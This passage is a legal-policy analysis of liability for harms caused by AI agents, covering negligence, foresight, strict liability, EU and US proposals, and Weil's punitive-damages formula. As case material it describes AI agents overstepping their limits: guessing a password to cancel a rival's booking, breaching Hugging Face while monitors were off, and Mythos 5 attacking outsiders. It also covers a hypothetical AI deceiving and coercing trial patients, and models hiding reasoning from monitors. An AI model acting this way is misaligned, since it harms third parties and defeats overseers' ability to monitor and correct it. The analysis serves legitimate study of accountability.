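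The rival's lawyer has the stronger argument. A victim can at least sue a thief whose choice breaks the causal chain, but would have nobody to sue if an AI agent's choice broke it. Even a human's crime does not break the chain if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), the court held a landlord liable for an intruder's attack on a tenant because the landlord had let security lapse while crime in the building rose. Similarly, the risk that an agent will knowingly do something it shouldn't is one of the main reasons to supervise it. California has already abolished the defense that an AI acted autonomously, which rules out part of the argument that an agent's choice breaks the chain.

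If agents were legal persons with their own assets, plaintiffs would have someone other than the company to sue, which would make the company's argument that the agent made an independent choice far more plausible. Any law that granted agents personhood would therefore have to state that their owners remain liable.

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) explains another way to describe independence, a framework by three Harvard scholars, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain. They borrow from medieval English law on animals and sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. A city's advice chatbot is a Pomeranian and an emergency-room system is a pit bull, both with owners who pay. A freely copied open model is a fox, and a dangerous system with no accountable owner is a wolf. Farrar presents the Hugging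 Face incident as one version of the wolf scenario, but it fits that category badly because OpenAI created the agents, gave them their task and ran them on its own account. The agents should not be treated as wild just because OpenAI was surprised by what they did.

The agent's foresight can also increase the company's liability without being imputed to the company. In a negligence claim, the note is evidence that a precaution was available and cheap, because a monitor that read the agent's reasoning could have raised the alarm before the slot was gone. The rival would not have to prove that the agent had a mind or that the company knew what the agent knew. Imputing the agent's intent to the company turns its carelessness into a deliberate wrong, which may bring punitive damages. But this can also hurt the victim, since insurers usually refuse to cover harm that the insured intended.

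Suppose the agent had written nothing. It never considered whose slot it was taking or whether it had permission, and it treated the password as one more obstacle. The cargo still spoils, but several of the rules would produce a different result.

| Rule | The agent wrote the warning | The agent never considered the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Employee analogy | Freight company answers for a deliberate wrong | Freight company answers for carelessness at most |
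| Ascribed intention (Ayres and Balkin) | Freight company answers for a deliberate wrong | Same result, because the loss was foreseeable |
| Rhode Island bill | Developer pays | Developer still pays, at least for negligence |
| No-fault proposal | Deployer may be guilty of hacking | Deployer may escape the hacking charge |
| Hawley and Murphy bill | Developer may be liable, and the note helps to prove that a safeguard was available | Developer may be liable, but the rival needs other evidence |
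| Legal personhood | Agent pays for a deliberate wrong | Agent pays for carelessness at most |

### The incentive to build agents that do not look ahead

If a company owes less for harm its agent didn't foresee, it has a reason to prefer an agent that doesn't think about consequences. Suppose an agent that looks ahead causes a $200,000 loss in two of every 10,000 jobs, always after foreseeing it, and an agent that doesn't look ahead causes the same loss in ten. The expected harm is $40 per job for the first agent and $200 for the second. If companies pay only for harm their agents foresaw, a company would pay $40 per job in damages for the first agent and nothing for the second, so it would save money by choosing the agent that does five times as much harm.

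The careful agent becomes the cheaper one if both agents are judged by what they should have foreseen, as the court judged the farmer in *Vaughan v Menlove*. It still costs $40 per job, while the thoughtless agent now costs $200.

The correction is less complete than it looks, however. Courts may punish foreseen harm more heavily, and victims may find unforeseen harm more difficult to prove. Let *m* be the multiple of ordinary damages that a company pays when its agent foresaw the harm, and *p* the share of victims who manage to prove that a thoughtless agent should have foreseen it. The careful agent is cheaper only if:

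*m* × $40 < *p* × $200

If foreseen harm brings triple damages and half the victims of thoughtless agents win their cases, the careful agent costs $120 per job and the thoughtless one $100. Companies again save money by using the thoughtless agent, even though the law formally judges both by an objective standard. A legislature that wants agents to look ahead should therefore use extra damages for foreseen harm sparingly and make it easier to prove what an agent should have foreseen.

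The standard also needs a minimum that doesn't depend on the model. If the only test were what a fresh copy of the model predicts from the same evidence, a developer could lower the standard by building a model with less foresight. The minimum should be what a competent human in the same job would have anticipated, and any port clerk would have known that refrigerated cargo spoils. An agent that can foresee more than the clerk should have to use that ability, as experts do. This slightly penalizes foresight, but surgeons are also held to a higher standard for their skill, and people still train as surgeons because the skill is worth having.

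Developers may also be unable to remove much of an agent's foresight. The port agent needed to predict that canceling a booking would free the slot, and an agent that can't predict the results of its actions is not much use. A developer could more easily change whether the agent pays attention to outsiders and, above all, whether it writes down what it notices. If written warnings increase damages, the easiest response is to train agents not to write them. That would be worse than having no rule about foresight, because monitors also use those warnings to stop the agent.

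At the hearing where Ohm testified, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, urged Congress to preserve people's ability to inspect models' reasoning. Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in a mixture of English and text that humans could not fully understand. If liability relied on agents' admissions, companies would have one more reason to let models reason this way.

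One reader of the no-fault proposal noted that liability without fault would remove the incentive to avoid testing. It would also remove the incentive to suppress agents' warnings, as long as it didn't also depend on the agent's intent. The Rhode Island bill comes closest to this, because the developer would pay whether or not the agent wrote anything down. Where fault still matters, lawmakers could require companies to keep readable records of what their agents do and why, and let courts presume that a missing record would have contained the warning.

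## How severity changes the standard of liability

The best-known American rule on severity and carelessness comes from a barge accident. In January 1944, a tug's crew adjusted the lines that held a row of barges in New York Harbor. One barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her hull, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. On board, he could have discovered the leak and called for help in time. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand held that the barge's owner had to bear part of the loss, and he put the test for carelessness into algebra. If a precaution costs B, the probability of harm is P and the loss would be L, it is careless to leave out the precaution when:

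B < P × L

Few precautions remove a danger completely, so P has to be the reduction in probability that the precaution achieves. Suppose a safeguard costs $200,000 and cuts the chance that an agent will cause a certain harm from 1% to 0.2%, a reduction of 0.8 percentage points. If the harm would cost $10 million, the safeguard is worth $80,000, and a company can leave it out without being negligent. The company must install it if the harm would cost more than $25 million, and at $100 million the safeguard is worth $800,000.

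A second safeguard at the same price might cut the remaining chance of harm from 0.2% to 0.1%. Even with $100 million at stake, that would reduce the expected harm by only $100,000, so a careful company may stop after the first safeguard. Strangers still face an expected harm of $200,000, and if the harm happens, they recover nothing under negligence law.

British judges have reached similar results without a formula. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), a chip of metal blinded a garage worker who already had only one good eye. Employers did not normally provide goggles for such work, but the House of Lords held that this employer should have, because the same accident would harm him much more than it would harm his colleagues. In the second *Wagon Mound* case (1966), oil from a ship in Sydney Harbour caught fire and damaged two other vessels. Although oil of that kind very rarely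 ignites on water, the company that had chartered the ship had to pay, because the possible damage was great and stopping the leak would have cost nothing.

Jurors seldom see Hand's formula, since judges usually just ask them what a reasonable person would have done. In experiments that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. Developers have to make this comparison to follow Hand's rule, so following it may lead jurors to punish them more heavily.

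A bigger problem with applying the formula to AI agents is that nobody has a reliable figure for P when the harm is rare and large. If the safeguard in the example cuts the risk by 0.08 percentage points instead of 0.8, it is worth $80,000 against a $100 million harm, and the company can leave it out. Both sides could probably find an expert to support their number. An error of that size matters far more when the worst outcome is a disaster than when it is a canceled booking.

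### Potential harm, actual harm and luck

The L in Hand's formula has to be potential severity, because a company must choose its precautions before it knows what will happen. If courts used actual severity, they would call a company careless for ignoring a danger that looked trivial at the time. Jurors already tend to judge precautions by the outcome. In an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), about a quarter of the participants who considered a flood risk in advance thought a city should pay for a precaution against it. More than half of those who learned that the flood had happened thought the city had been negligent.

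Damages, by contrast, should depend on how severe the harm actually was. The victim needs compensation for the loss, and a company that pays for each loss will, on average, pay the expected harm. If it had to pay $100 million whenever an agent might have done $100 million of damage, it would pay far more than the harm it caused and would abandon many useful activities.

The extent of a harm, unlike its type, does not have to be foreseeable. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burned a worker's lip. The burn turned cancerous and killed him, and his employer had to pay for the death, although nobody would have expected it. An agent's developer could likewise owe a large sum for a small, foreseeable error that harmed someone unusually vulnerable.

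When damages depend on the harm done, the amount a careless person owes depends heavily on luck. Jeremy Waldron, in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss* (1995), imagined two drivers who look away from the road for the same brief moment. One hits a cyclist and owes $5 million, while the other hits no one and owes nothing. The difference is hard to defend on the basis of blame alone. The usual defense is that somebody has to bear the cyclist's loss, and the careless driver is a better candidate than the cyclist. Insurance also helps, because the lucky driver contributes too by paying premiums based on risk.

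That defense is weaker for the most severe harms. Small errors average out for a company that runs an agent a million times, but a rare disaster may ruin one developer and cause more damage than it can pay for, while equally careless competitors carry on. OpenAI was lucky in July 2026, because damages for the Hugging Face breach would cover only the limited harm its agents did, not the harm they could have done.

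### How much of a risky activity to carry on

Hand's rule is about how carefully a company does something. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that harm also depends on how much of it the company does. A careful driver who covers 20,000 miles a year will hit more people than an equally careful driver who covers 2,000. Courts ask whether someone drove carefully but almost never whether the trip was worth making, because judging that would require knowing what each trip was worth to the driver.

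An agent might have every reasonable safeguard and still cause strangers an expected $30 of harm per job. A company could use it for 1,000 jobs that earn $50 each and another 1,000 that earn $10 each. Under negligence, the company owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it runs all 2,000 jobs, earning $60,000 while strangers lose $60,000. Under strict liability, it has to pay an average of $30 per job, so it runs only the $50 jobs. It earns $50,000 and pays out $30,000, which raises society's net gain from zero to $20,000. The company decides which jobs are worthwhile using information only it has, so a court doesn't have to.

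This argument applies especially well to AI agents because running another copy costs so little. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. A jury could sensibly ask why the monitors were off, but would have no good way to decide whether 500 agents would have been enough.

Shavell also showed that strict liability removes some of victims' reason to limit their own exposure. Under negligence, they have that reason because they bear the losses that careful companies cause. A potential victim with servers on the internet can do a good deal to protect them, and courts can preserve its incentive to do so by reducing damages if it was careless. However, that would not make it consider whether to put so many servers online. The lost incentive matters little for most people whom agents might hurt, because they could not avoid exposure without giving up ordinary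 life.

A better objection to making operators pay for all the harm their agents cause is that operators receive only part of the benefit, so they may do too little useful work. For example, an agent that finds flaws in widely used software protects everyone who uses it, while its operator earns only a fee. But this is a better reason for governments to subsidize the work than to leave the people it injures to bear the losses.

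Shavell's argument depends on how much expected harm remains after reasonable care, whether it comes from frequent small losses or rare large ones. High severity still strengthens the case for strict liability, because courts using Hand's formula have to estimate a probability that nobody knows. Under strict liability, the developer has to make that estimate and pays if it guesses too low.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

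Courts imposed strict liability for certain activities long before economists explained why. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired competent contractors to build a reservoir. The water broke through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbor's coal mine, and the mill owner had to pay although he had not been careless himself. American courts developed this into strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. Blasting meets this test, but driving does not, partly because nearly everyone drives.

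Severity alone does not justify strict liability. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic, flammable chemical leaked from a tank car in a rail yard near Chicago, and the cleanup cost nearly $1 million. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the chemical's maker strictly liable for shipping it. He reasoned that someone's carelessness had probably caused the leak and that negligence law could deal with that. Strict liability is for dangers that care cannot remove, where it may make sense to do less of the activity or do it somewhere else.

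The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models abnormally dangerous. It gives three reasons: the harm could be grave, reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, and a few companies profit from it. The third reason is not part of the traditional test, but it serves a purpose similar to the requirement that the activity be uncommon. Very few companies train the models behind agents, even though millions of people may use them, and the bill exempts users and independent deployers.

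It is harder to say whether care can remove the risk. Much of the danger in the Hugging Face incident looks like Posner's leaking tank car, because OpenAI could have reduced it by running its monitors. Negligence law can cover that kind of failure. The case for calling the activity abnormally dangerous depends on the risk that remains after a developer has taken every reasonable precaution, and researchers know much less about that risk. A legislature can act before they know more, but a judge applying the common-law test has to wait, which is one reason Calo's doubts about courts seem well founded.

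### Tigers, dogs and cattle

The law of animals combined severity and foresight much earlier. Someone who keeps an animal of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is strictly liable for the injuries it causes, because everybody knows that tigers can kill and the law therefore presumes foresight. For a normally harmless species, such as the dog, the common law imposes strict liability only if there is evidence that the owner knew the particular animal was dangerous. Otherwise, the victim must prove negligence.

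The rule for wild animals depends entirely on the species. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a performer inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was in practice no more dangerous than a cow. The circus was still strictly liable, because elephants as a species are dangerous. This rule means courts don't have to assess each animal's temperament, but it treats a very safe elephant the same as a dangerous one.

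A new AI model is like an animal of an unknown species, because its developer can learn its habits only by testing it. Once tests have shown a dangerous tendency, the rule for dogs works well. For example, anyone who has read the UK AI Security Institute's results on Mythos 5 has good reason to know that the model may attack outsiders during hacking exercises. But like other rules based on knowledge, this one gives owners a reason not to look for dangerous tendencies. Many American states removed this problem for dogs with statutes that make owners strictly liable for bites, including the first.

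Cattle are a better comparison for many agents. At common law, a farmer whose cattle stray onto a neighbor's land and eat the crops is strictly liable, even though cattle are not very dangerous and the harm is modest. The harm is predictable when cattle are not fenced in, and the farmer is the person who can build the fence. An agent that strays into other people's computers fits this description closely. The cattle rule suggests that strict liability can make sense for mild harms too, if they are foreseeable in kind and one party controls the animal.

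### The European instruments

In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed a statute that would have graded liability by risk. A system would count as high-risk if it had significant potential to cause harm at random and beyond what people could reasonably expect. Lawmakers would judge that potential by how severe and likely the harm was, how autonomously the system made decisions and how people used it. Liability would thus have been stricter for unforeseeable behavior, which helps the defendant in a negligence case.

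Under Parliament's proposal, operators of systems on an official high-risk list would have been strictly liable and would have had to carry insurance. Operators of other systems would have been liable unless they could prove they were not at fault. Strict liability would have been capped at €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for property damage and certain financial losses, with each cap shared among everyone harmed by the same operation. If a system killed ten people at once, their families would receive at most €200,000 each. The caps would therefore have reduced operators' payments most in the severe cases where the proposal made them easiest to hold liable.

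The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could have presumed that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only if causation was excessively difficult for the victim to prove. Severity would have changed the burden of proof but not the standard of liability. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

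The surviving instrument is the new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on remote servers, but excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the directive, people can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and loss of data, but not for property or data used only for professional purposes. Companies cannot claim, and nobody can claim for purely financial loss. The directive covers the sleeper burned by the stove, but not Hugging Face, the owner of the spoiled cargo or the man who lost his place in the fitness class.

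The directive applies the same standard of liability however severe the harm. A victim has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Severity matters only indirectly, because people are entitled to expect more safety from a product that could kill them, such as a life-sustaining medical device. The directive also drops the old law's €500 minimum for property damage and its optional national cap on total liability for identical defective items, both of which depended on the size of the loss.

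Foresight still matters because a manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product, although member states may restrict this defense. That control can last for years when a company keeps updating its software. The test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so a developer can't rely on the defense just because it chose not to look.

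American bills include some of these ideas. The AI LEAD Act would sometimes let a court infer a defect from the incident itself, according to the text on congress.wiki. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that no major jurisdiction had passed a law directly addressing liability for autonomous agents by mid-2026, though California's ban on blaming the AI for harm comes close.

### Tiers for the most capable agents

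*Liability Frameworks for Agentic AI Systems*, a proposal at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, would apply strict liability to a top tier of "High-Capability Agentic AI". It responds to a safety audit of OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run on their own machines. The audit found that OpenClaw could misunderstand its user's intent, follow instructions that an attacker hid in its input, and let one failure cause others. Companies in the top tier would have to log everything their agents did and set aside capital according to risk, as banks do. A safe harbor would protect companies from liability if they met conditions for "constitutional AI governance".

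The logging requirement is the most useful part, because courts need to know what an agent did under any standard of liability. Capability is a less convincing basis for the tiers, because a brilliant agent that can only edit a document endangers fewer people than a mediocre one with access to a hospital's pumps. The safe harbor is also risky if it rewards a training method instead of results. Anthropic developed constitutional AI, which usually means training a model to follow written principles, and it also built Mythos 5, which attacked outsiders more often than any other model in the AI Security Institute's tests.

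The Future of Life Institute's bill would base strict liability mainly on actual harm. Developers would be strictly liable if their models killed 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or destroyed more than $1 billion of property. The deaths or injuries could come from one event or add up over twelve months. Potential severity also matters, because the bill covers only models capable of such harm whose developers have used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, the developer would be strictly liable only for foreseeable catastrophes in the following five years. For smaller harms, a companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would class frontier models as products, so that victims could sue over defects.

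Negotiators in the US Senate used a severity threshold without strict liability. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that their September draft would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design them with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, spoke of biological and nuclear threats, while Senator Maria Cantwell also wanted experts to test for sophisticated cyberattacks. As Cruz described it, the draft might not have covered an incident like the Hugging Face breach. An earlier discussion draft from March, the Trump America AI Act, would instead have required developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A developer whose agent predictably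 cancels strangers' bookings might breach the duty in the March draft but not the September one.

The September duty also looks more like regulation than negligence. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps and could send auditors to test their products. Neither of Rozen's articles mentions lawsuits by victims, and it was unclear what would count as reasonable. The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. If those included a strict liability law like the Future of Life Institute's, the worst harms could fall under a weaker rule than the state had chosen.

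Nobody had published the draft's text by mid-September (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, are preparing their own bills on testing and company liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

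### Vladeck's case and the insurance alternative

All these schemes assume that strict liability, if it has a place, belongs at the dangerous end of the scale. David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, defended it on other grounds in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), which was mainly about driverless cars. He thought ordinary law could handle most crashes, because investigators would find a defect or a human mistake. For the few crashes that nobody could explain, he proposed strict liability without reference to fault. He expected driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers and did not claim that they were abnormally dangerous.

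Vladeck argued that the victim of an unexplained crash has done nothing wrong, and that the manufacturer can spread the cost among its customers. He also argued that it wastes money to litigate over fault that nobody can find, and thought that companies might innovate more under a strict but predictable rule than under one that leaves them guessing what a jury will decide. The investigation of Mythos 5's attack supports his argument. The AI Security Institute could replay the attack many times and still could not fully explain it, and few victims of an ordinary accident could pay for an investigation like that.

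The contrary view is that negligence liability and private insurance are enough. Companies would pay when they were careless, and their insurers would charge more for risky agents and insist on safeguards, much as boiler insurers sent inspectors into nineteenth-century factories. People and businesses would insure themselves against the remaining accidents, as they already do against fire and illness, and could collect without a lawsuit. Careful developers would not have to pay for harm they could not reasonably have prevented. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises a related concern, that companies with fewer resources might end up building the agents for particular fields, and that these agents would be less safe. Strict liability could have this effect if it deterred the companies with the most to lose.

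In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) supports part of this case. He argues that laws written for a new technology usually follow a wave of fear, favor established companies and go out of date, while general rules of tort and contract adapt case by case. He also cites Anat Lior's work on private insurance as an alternative to regulation in some contexts. His warning applies with some force to official lists of high-risk systems, which fix the categories before anyone knows how people will use the technology. But it does not favor negligence over strict liability, because the strict liability rules for reservoirs, tigers and cattle are also general common law, and judges could extend them without a new statute.

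Insurance does not settle the choice between negligence and strict liability, because companies can insure against either. In the earlier example, a careful company's agent still causes $30 of expected harm per job. Under negligence, the company's insurer does not have to pay for that harm, so it does not charge for it, and the company runs too many jobs. The victims' insurers, which have no control over the agent, pay instead. Negligence with insurance works well when reasonable care removes nearly all the danger. Otherwise, Shavell's objection still applies, and uninsured victims bear the loss themselves.

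### Classifying a general-purpose agent

Tiers based on field work fairly well for specialized products but less well for general-purpose agents. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems before they cause harm, has four levels of risk, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* expects agents in fields such as healthcare, policing and critical infrastructure to fall into the high-risk level. But a general-purpose agent might both book a restaurant and reorder someone's heart medicine. If lawmakers classify it by the worst thing it could do, almost every capable agent belongs in the top tier, and the tiers no longer separate riskier agents from safer ones. If they classify it by its typical use, the lenient rule applies even when it makes a rare lethal error.

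*Mind The Gap* (2026) compares legal definitions of agentic AI with the technical documentation of six leading developers. It finds that the definitions cover systems with no special risk and miss the engineering decisions that make an agent dangerous. Two products built on the same model can differ mainly in whether the agent has a payment card, a password or the ability to delete files.

Who does the classifying matters as much as the definition. A legislature is slow, and a developer knows its own product best but has an incentive to understate the danger. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) addresses this by proposing strict liability as the default for highly capable general systems. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing, for example, that its system posed negligible expected harm, if an agency or an accredited auditor accepted its safety case. This sensibly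 puts the burden of proof on the party with the information, though an auditor who depends on developers for work may be too easily persuaded.

*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a standard of care based on each action rather than on a classification of the agent. An agent would have to describe its plan and get confirmation before doing anything irreversible, financially significant, legally consequential or likely to affect a third party. It could make the restaurant booking without confirmation but would need approval for the heart medicine. The standard is close to applying Hand's formula one step at a time. If a confirmation costs $2 of someone's time and prevents one mistake in every 1,000 requests, it is worthwhile when the mistake would cost more than $2,000.

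The difficulty is recognizing the dangerous action when it comes. Software outside the agent can recognize obvious cases, such as a payment or a command to erase a disk. It would have more trouble with the agent at the port, whose guessed password would look like an ordinary login. Leaving the judgment to the agent is worse, since Mythos 5 treated most of the evidence of a real target as part of a simulation.

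Nobody has to classify the action in advance to decide who pays, however, because a court can look at what happened. Lawmakers could attach strict liability to certain types of harm, such as physical injury or intrusion into a stranger's computer, whatever kind of agent caused it. The rule for cattle works this way, since liability depends on the trespass and not on how the animal is classified. Developers would know beforehand which harms they had to pay for, and could judge which products were likely to cause them.

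### The edge of a tier

Any threshold creates odd results near the line, and a large difference between the tiers makes them worse. Under the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill, a careful developer whose model killed 99 people in a year might owe nothing unless a victim could prove a defect, but would be strictly liable if the model killed one more. The first victim's family might wait months to learn which rule applied to them. Legislators also have no principled way to choose the number. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model that imminently threatened to kill or injure more than 50 people, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

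Capability thresholds give companies a reason to stay just below them. A developer could finish a training run slightly below 10²⁶ operations, or divide a task among several smaller models. Lawyers would also fight over classification, restoring some of the expense that strict liability is supposed to save.

Hand's formula has no such threshold, since the required precautions increase gradually with the potential harm, but it needs a probability of harm, which is missing. One compromise keeps negligence in the middle of the severity scale but makes the company prove that it took reasonable care, as the European Parliament proposed for systems outside its high-risk list. A company just below the strict liability threshold would then have to produce its tests and logs to escape liability, so the victim would be much less disadvantaged by a case falling below it.

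## Harms too large for the liable company to pay

A court cannot collect more than the defendant has, under either negligence or strict liability. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can pay at most $10 billion, so its expected payment is only $10 million. It has no financial reason to spend $30 million on a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $100 million in expected harm.

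### Judgment-proof companies

Lawyers call a company like this judgment-proof because it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such defendants take too little care, engage in too much dangerous activity and have little reason to insure themselves fully. The company would have to pay the premium on a policy covering the whole $100 billion, but most of that coverage would be for losses it could otherwise leave to its victims.

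Shavell also found that negligence can work better than strict liability here. Suppose the only available safeguard costs $6 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it cuts the company's expected payment from $10 million to $5 million, so the company saves money by leaving it out. Under negligence, a company that installs the safeguard has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, so it will spend the $6 million to avoid the whole $10 million. This is a problem for proposals that reserve strict liability for the worst harms, because those are the harms most likely to exceed a developer's assets. But negligence has this advantage only if someone can tell the court which safeguard the developer should have used. Gabriel Weil, the legal scholar who championed the Rhode Island bill, expects that to be hard while nobody knows how to build safe systems.

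Even $10 billion is probably more than victims could collect. Much of an AI company's value depends on investors' expectations of future profits, which would fall when its model caused a disaster. A parent company can also protect its assets by putting the riskiest work in a subsidiary that has few, since courts seldom make shareholders pay a subsidiary's debts. Users may have even less money. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of terrorists who use AI to build a weapon. They would be liable, but a court could rarely recover a meaningful amount from them.

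### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. He would use punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the plaintiff's actual loss. Courts normally award them to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would also award them in smaller cases that reveal a risk of uninsurable harm, because after a catastrophe there may be no working court or surviving company to sue.

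In *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the AXRP podcast, Weil listed three kinds of harm that ordinary damages cannot cover. The first two are human extinction and a disaster so disruptive that courts stop working. The third is a harm that leaves the courts intact but exceeds any plausible insurance policy, such as a million deaths.

His main example is an AI system that a company puts in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. When the system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part instead of telling its supervisors. Perhaps a few hundred of them fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the company deployed a system that would deceive people to finish a task, and it could not have been sure beforehand that the result would be so mild. The Hugging Face breach looks like a similar case, since the agents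 did modest damage but had considerable access.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested something similar, with extra damages that rise by a fixed formula with the number of listed warning signs present in a case. He wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil objects that many of the signs are matters of degree and that nothing justifies weighting them equally.

### The formula

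Weil sets out his own formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages awarded to one plaintiff, S, are:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the uninsurable harm that the developer should have expected when it trained or deployed the system. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total payable harm expected from the system, so CP / CT is the plaintiff's share of that total. EP measures how far the precautions that would have protected this plaintiff would also have reduced the uninsurable risk, and EA is the average of EP across all payable harms. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce it by only 10%, EP is 0.2. A patient whom the system deceived might have an EP of 1, and a patient who suffered the same injury from an arithmetic mistake might have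 an EP of 0.2, in which case the first would receive five times as much.

Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, so N is $10 million. Only one kind of warning case is possible, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, and its victims would lose $20 million. CT is then $20,000, and CP / CT is 1,000. The last fraction is 1 because there is nothing to average, so S is $10 billion. With a single kind of warning case, S equals the expected catastrophic harm divided by the probability of the warning case. A one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $10 billion costs the developer an expected $10 million, which equals the expected uninsurable harm it created.

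The result depends on treating CT as an expected value, estimated in advance. Weil also says a jury could estimate CT by adding up the payable harm the system has actually done. In the example, that total is $20 million, so the award falls to $10 million. The developer would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying it, for an expected cost of $10,000, which would deter almost nothing. The two methods give the same result only when a warning case is nearly certain to happen, so a legislature adopting the formula would have to specify that CT be estimated in advance.

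An advantage of the formula is that a developer gains little by reducing small harms while leaving the large risk alone. If the developer halves CT without changing N, the expected total stays the same and each remaining victim receives a larger share of it. The developer can reduce that total only by reducing N or by eliminating the payable cases.

### Weil's view of foreseeability

The formula grades liability by severity and foresight, because N depends on how bad a catastrophe could be and how likely a reasonable person would have judged it to be, given what the developer knew or should have known. The accident itself should not raise that estimate, though experts may use it to decide which dangers to examine.

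The victim must first establish proximate cause. Weil thinks harm from a misaligned AI system should count as foreseeable here because the heads of AI companies talk publicly about the danger. Since they could hardly foresee exactly how a system would hurt someone, he wants courts to describe the harm in general terms. He concedes that there is no single precedent to overturn and that results will vary from case to case. A broad description is less worrying here than in deciding whether the developer was careless, because the size of the award still depends on an estimate of particular dangers. A developer that shows it had good reason to think the worst outcomes impossible would owe little beyond the victim's own loss.

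### The Constitution and punitive damages

American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and Weil would drop that requirement. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued in the 1990s that punitive damages should make up for cases where wrongdoers escape paying. If only one polluter in ten gets caught, that one should pay ten times the harm it caused. Weil extends this reasoning to defendants who escape paying because the damages would be too large to collect. But courts have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's rule in the decades since, and Weil does not expect them to adopt his.

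The Supreme Court has also limited such awards under the Constitution's due process clause. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it held that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the plaintiff's loss. The patients in the example lost $20 million, so nine times their loss is $180 million, less than 2% of the $10 billion that the formula requires. Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where the Court let a company collect $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost it far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that "potential harm" means potential harm to the plaintiff. Almost all of Weil's $10 trillion in potential harm would fall on other people.

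Weil replies that a state statute could announce the damages in advance, which would give companies the fair notice that due process requires. This would address the objection about surprise but not the one in *Philip Morris*. He writes in a comment for the Institute for Law & AI that lawmakers could "tweak" tort doctrine to deal with very large harms. He was more cautious in his interview with AXRP, where he said the change to punitive damages would be hard to achieve and would probably need legislation.

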